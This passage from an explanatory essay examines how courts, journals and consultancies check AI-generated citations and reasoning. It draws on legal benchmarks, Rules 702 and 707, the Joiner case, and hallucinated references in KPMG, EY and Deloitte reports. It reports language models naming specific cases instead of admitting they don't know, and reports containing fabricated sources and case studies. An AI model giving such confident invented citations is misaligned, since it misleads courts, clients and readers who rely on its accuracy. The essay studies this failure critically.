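A model without a search tool is particularly likely to produce such citations. In *LegalCiteBench*, Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) gave 21 models legal questions based on 1,000 real US court opinions and asked them to name the cases that each court had cited. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 6.8 out of 100. The wrong answers weren't necessarily invented, because a model could name a real and relevant case that the court had not cited. But when they scored poorly on tasks of this kind, 20 of the 21 models still named a specific case or citation more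 than 94% of the time instead of saying that they didn't know.

The models scored much higher when asked whether a given case was the right one to cite, but these scores are hard to interpret. A model with only 1.5 billion parameters had scored almost zero at naming cases from a question, yet it scored 90.8 on this task, compared with 70.4 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its high score may reflect a tendency to give one kind of verdict rather than legal knowledge.

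### Real cases that do not support the argument

A clerk can check within minutes whether a case is in a legal database. But someone has to read the case to find out whether it supports a lawyer's statement, and even the opposing side, which has every reason to read it, may not.

In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeal court found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in a lawyer's opening brief were fabricated. Most of the cases were real, but many did not discuss the topics he cited them for. The court fined him $10,000. It declined to award legal fees to the other side, whose lawyers had apparently not noticed the fabrications until the court pointed them out.

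In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) tested whether models can catch this fault. US lawyers often follow a citation with a short note in brackets on what the court held or why. Using 180 such notes from real briefs as examples, they had a model write 849 accurate notes on 85 decisions of New York's highest court. A model then altered these to produce 1,698 notes that the cited decision contradicts and 849 that contain something the decision never mentions.

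Seven models read each full decision and judged whether it supported the note. The table shows how often they wrongly answered that it did.

| Model | Notes the decision contradicts | Notes with something it never mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 2.4% | 8.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 1.2% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.1% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 3.0% | 12.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7% | 13.4% |
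| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.4% | 48.8% |

On average, the models passed 4.3% of the contradicted notes and 15.4% of those with an unmentioned detail. Llama accounts for much of the difference. Without it, the second figure falls to 9.9%, which is still more than twice the first.

The models were most accurate, at 97%, when an alteration removed a condition stated in the decision, such as changing "admissible if" to "admissible regardless of". They were only 72% accurate when a note mentioned a relevant earlier case that the decision does not cite. If the drug report had cited its trial for "all adults", it would have made something like this harder kind of error, because the trial paper contains nothing about older patients that would contradict the recommendation.

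Some of the models' apparent errors are defensible. One note described an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision gives only the number of the traffic law, so the note counts as unsupported, although the description is legally accurate. A lawyer might well accept it under Rashkin and colleagues' standard, which lets a reader fill in context. Demir and Canbaz don't report having lawyers review the labels. They say Gemini 3 Flash extracted the examples, and it may also have written the test notes, which could have helped it come first.

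Demir and Canbaz suggest combining several models, since all seven were wrong together on only eight notes. The gain from a simple vote might be small, because at least four models were wrong on 4.7% of the notes. A majority was therefore right on about 95%, while Gemini 3 Flash alone was right on 97%.

A lawyer can also describe cases accurately but argue badly from them. Courts have no separate test for this, but the other side can attack the argument, the judge decides whether to accept it, and a higher court may review the decision. This process examines legal reasoning closely and takes lawyers and judges many hours. It works less well when one side has no lawyer or, as in *Noland*, when the opponent misses the problem.

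### Facts, method and application

For expert witnesses, US federal courts do separate evidence from inference. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, the party calling an expert must show that the testimony will probably help the court and that three further conditions are more likely than not to hold:

1. The testimony is based on sufficient facts or data.
2. It is the product of reliable principles and methods.
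3. The opinion reflects a reliable application of those principles and methods to the facts of the case.

Suppose an expert testifies that a 75-year-old should have received drug B, citing the hypothetical trial. A judge could accept the trial's figures and the method of comparing hospital rates, but exclude the opinion because the expert applied a result from patients aged 18 to 60 to a 75-year-old.

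The Supreme Court considered a similar leap in *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997). Robert Joiner, an electrician with lung cancer, had worked with equipment containing fluid contaminated by PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals. His experts relied on real studies to argue that PCBs had contributed to his cancer. In one set of experiments, infant mice developed tumours after researchers injected them with massive doses. Joiner was an adult with much lower exposure and a different type of cancer.

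The studies of people fit no better. Researchers at an Italian factory found more lung cancer deaths than expected but were unwilling to attribute them to PCBs. At an American plant, the increase was not statistically significant. A Norwegian study did not mention PCBs, and the people in a Japanese study had also been exposed to other possible carcinogens.

The Supreme Court ruled that the trial judge had been entitled to exclude the experts' opinions. A judge may find "too great an analytical gap between the data and the opinion proffered", and need not accept a link that rests only on the expert's word. In Toulmin's terms, the experts had data and a claim but no adequate warrant.

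Joiner's experts said they had weighed all the studies together, and Justice John Paul Stevens, who dissented in part, thought scientists could reasonably work that way. Several studies that are each inconclusive can together make a conclusion likely, so a judge who rejects them one at a time may miss their combined support for it. This objection also applies to checking AI reports step by step.

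Judges have not always applied the rule fully, even though it required them to examine the expert's inference. When the federal judiciary amended the rule in 2023, the committee responsible explained that many courts had wrongly left the jury to decide whether an expert had enough facts and had applied the method reliably.

The examination is also expensive. Lawyers question the expert before trial, both sides file arguments, and the judge may hold a hearing at which rival experts testify. Courts can manage this because they normally examine only the opinions that one side challenges. A company that uses an AI to produce thousands of reports a day could not examine each one this way.

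### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applies to witnesses, so it doesn't cover an AI's analysis that a party offers without an expert to present it. In August 2025, the federal judiciary published a proposed Rule 707 for comment. It would require such machine-generated evidence to meet the same conditions as an expert's opinion, with an exception for simple scientific instruments. The comment period ended in February 2026.

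The rule was not in force in late 2026. Several judicial bodies must approve an amendment, then the Supreme Court must adopt it by 1 May, and Congress then has a period in which to block it. A proposal published in August 2025 could take effect on 1 December 2027 at the earliest.

If adopted, Rule 707 would require a judge to consider whether an AI had applied a reliable method to the facts of the case. It would cover only evidence, so a lawyer could still use an AI's legal research in a brief without meeting the rule's conditions. It also would not specify how a judge should examine a system that cannot testify. The party offering the output might still need an expert to explain how the AI reached it.

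### Journals and conferences

Scientific publishers leave most reference checking to authors. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, advises verifying references against a database such as PubMed or the original sources, but acknowledges that only some journals check every reference. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, holds authors responsible for whatever an AI contributes to their papers and can reject a paper without review for breaking its rules on AI use. Zhao and colleagues found that most invented references in their sample of preprints survived into the journal versions.

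In January 2026, the detection company GPTZero announced that it had found invented references in more than 50 papers accepted by NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, or about 1.1% of the accepted papers. The organisers replied that incorrect references do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. This is true, since an experiment can be sound even if the paper reporting it cites a source that doesn't exist. Reviewers therefore have to judge the content separately.

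Peer review is the only procedure here that requires someone to judge the conclusions of every submission. NeurIPS reviewers, for example, assess whether evidence supports a paper's claims, and authors must state in a checklist whether the abstract reflects the paper's scope. But reviewers give overall scores and comments, and do not normally list and mark each inference as a program can with each reference.

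Peer reviewers' verdicts also vary. In 2021, NeurIPS sent 882 papers to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on 23% of them. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The experiment shows how much a decision can depend on who reads the paper, but it doesn't isolate disagreement about reasoning, because reviewers also consider originality and importance.

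This judgment takes far more work than a title search. Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe (2021), in *A billion-dollar donation*, estimated that reviewers worldwide spent over 100 million hours on journal articles in 2020, and that the time US reviewers spent was alone worth more than $1.5 billion.

### Consultancy reports

Consultancies publish reports without outside peer review, although governments and companies may act on them. In June 2026, GPTZero examined a KPMG report from October 2025 on how companies use AI agents. According to Engadget's *A report on the benefits of AI was reportedly full of AI*, only 5 of the KPMG report's 45 citations accurately pointed to real sources, and the *Financial Times* verified the inaccuracies. The newspaper's confirmation matters because GPTZero sells software that detects such errors.

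The other 40 sources were not necessarily invented. City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations* puts the number of fake titles at 40, but a fake title can still lead to a real page. The false case studies were more serious. The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report designed to sell clients* describes false claims about the use of AI at the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London. All four disputed the claims. KPMG then dropped the report, according to a trade-press story listed in the AI Incident Database. GPTZero's chief executive, Edward Tian, warned that people and AI systems would repeat such errors because they trust large consultancies.

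The consultancy EY Canada recalled a report in May 2026 after an investigation found that up to 60% of its references were hallucinated. AB magazine's *AI content review is crucial* points out that the report also contradicted itself. Its summary put the global market for loyalty points at more than $200 billion, of which customers had left 30% to 50% ($60 billion to $100 billion) unused. Later pages put the unused points alone at more than $200 billion. A reference check would not have found this contradiction.

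A similar case in Australia shows how an institution can correct references without re-examining the argument they support. In 2025, Deloitte corrected invented references in a report for a government department and refunded part of its fee. The department said the recommendations had not changed. Christopher Rudge, the academic who had exposed the errors, noticed that the new version sometimes replaced one invented reference with several real ones. He took this as a sign that the original claims had not been based on any particular source.
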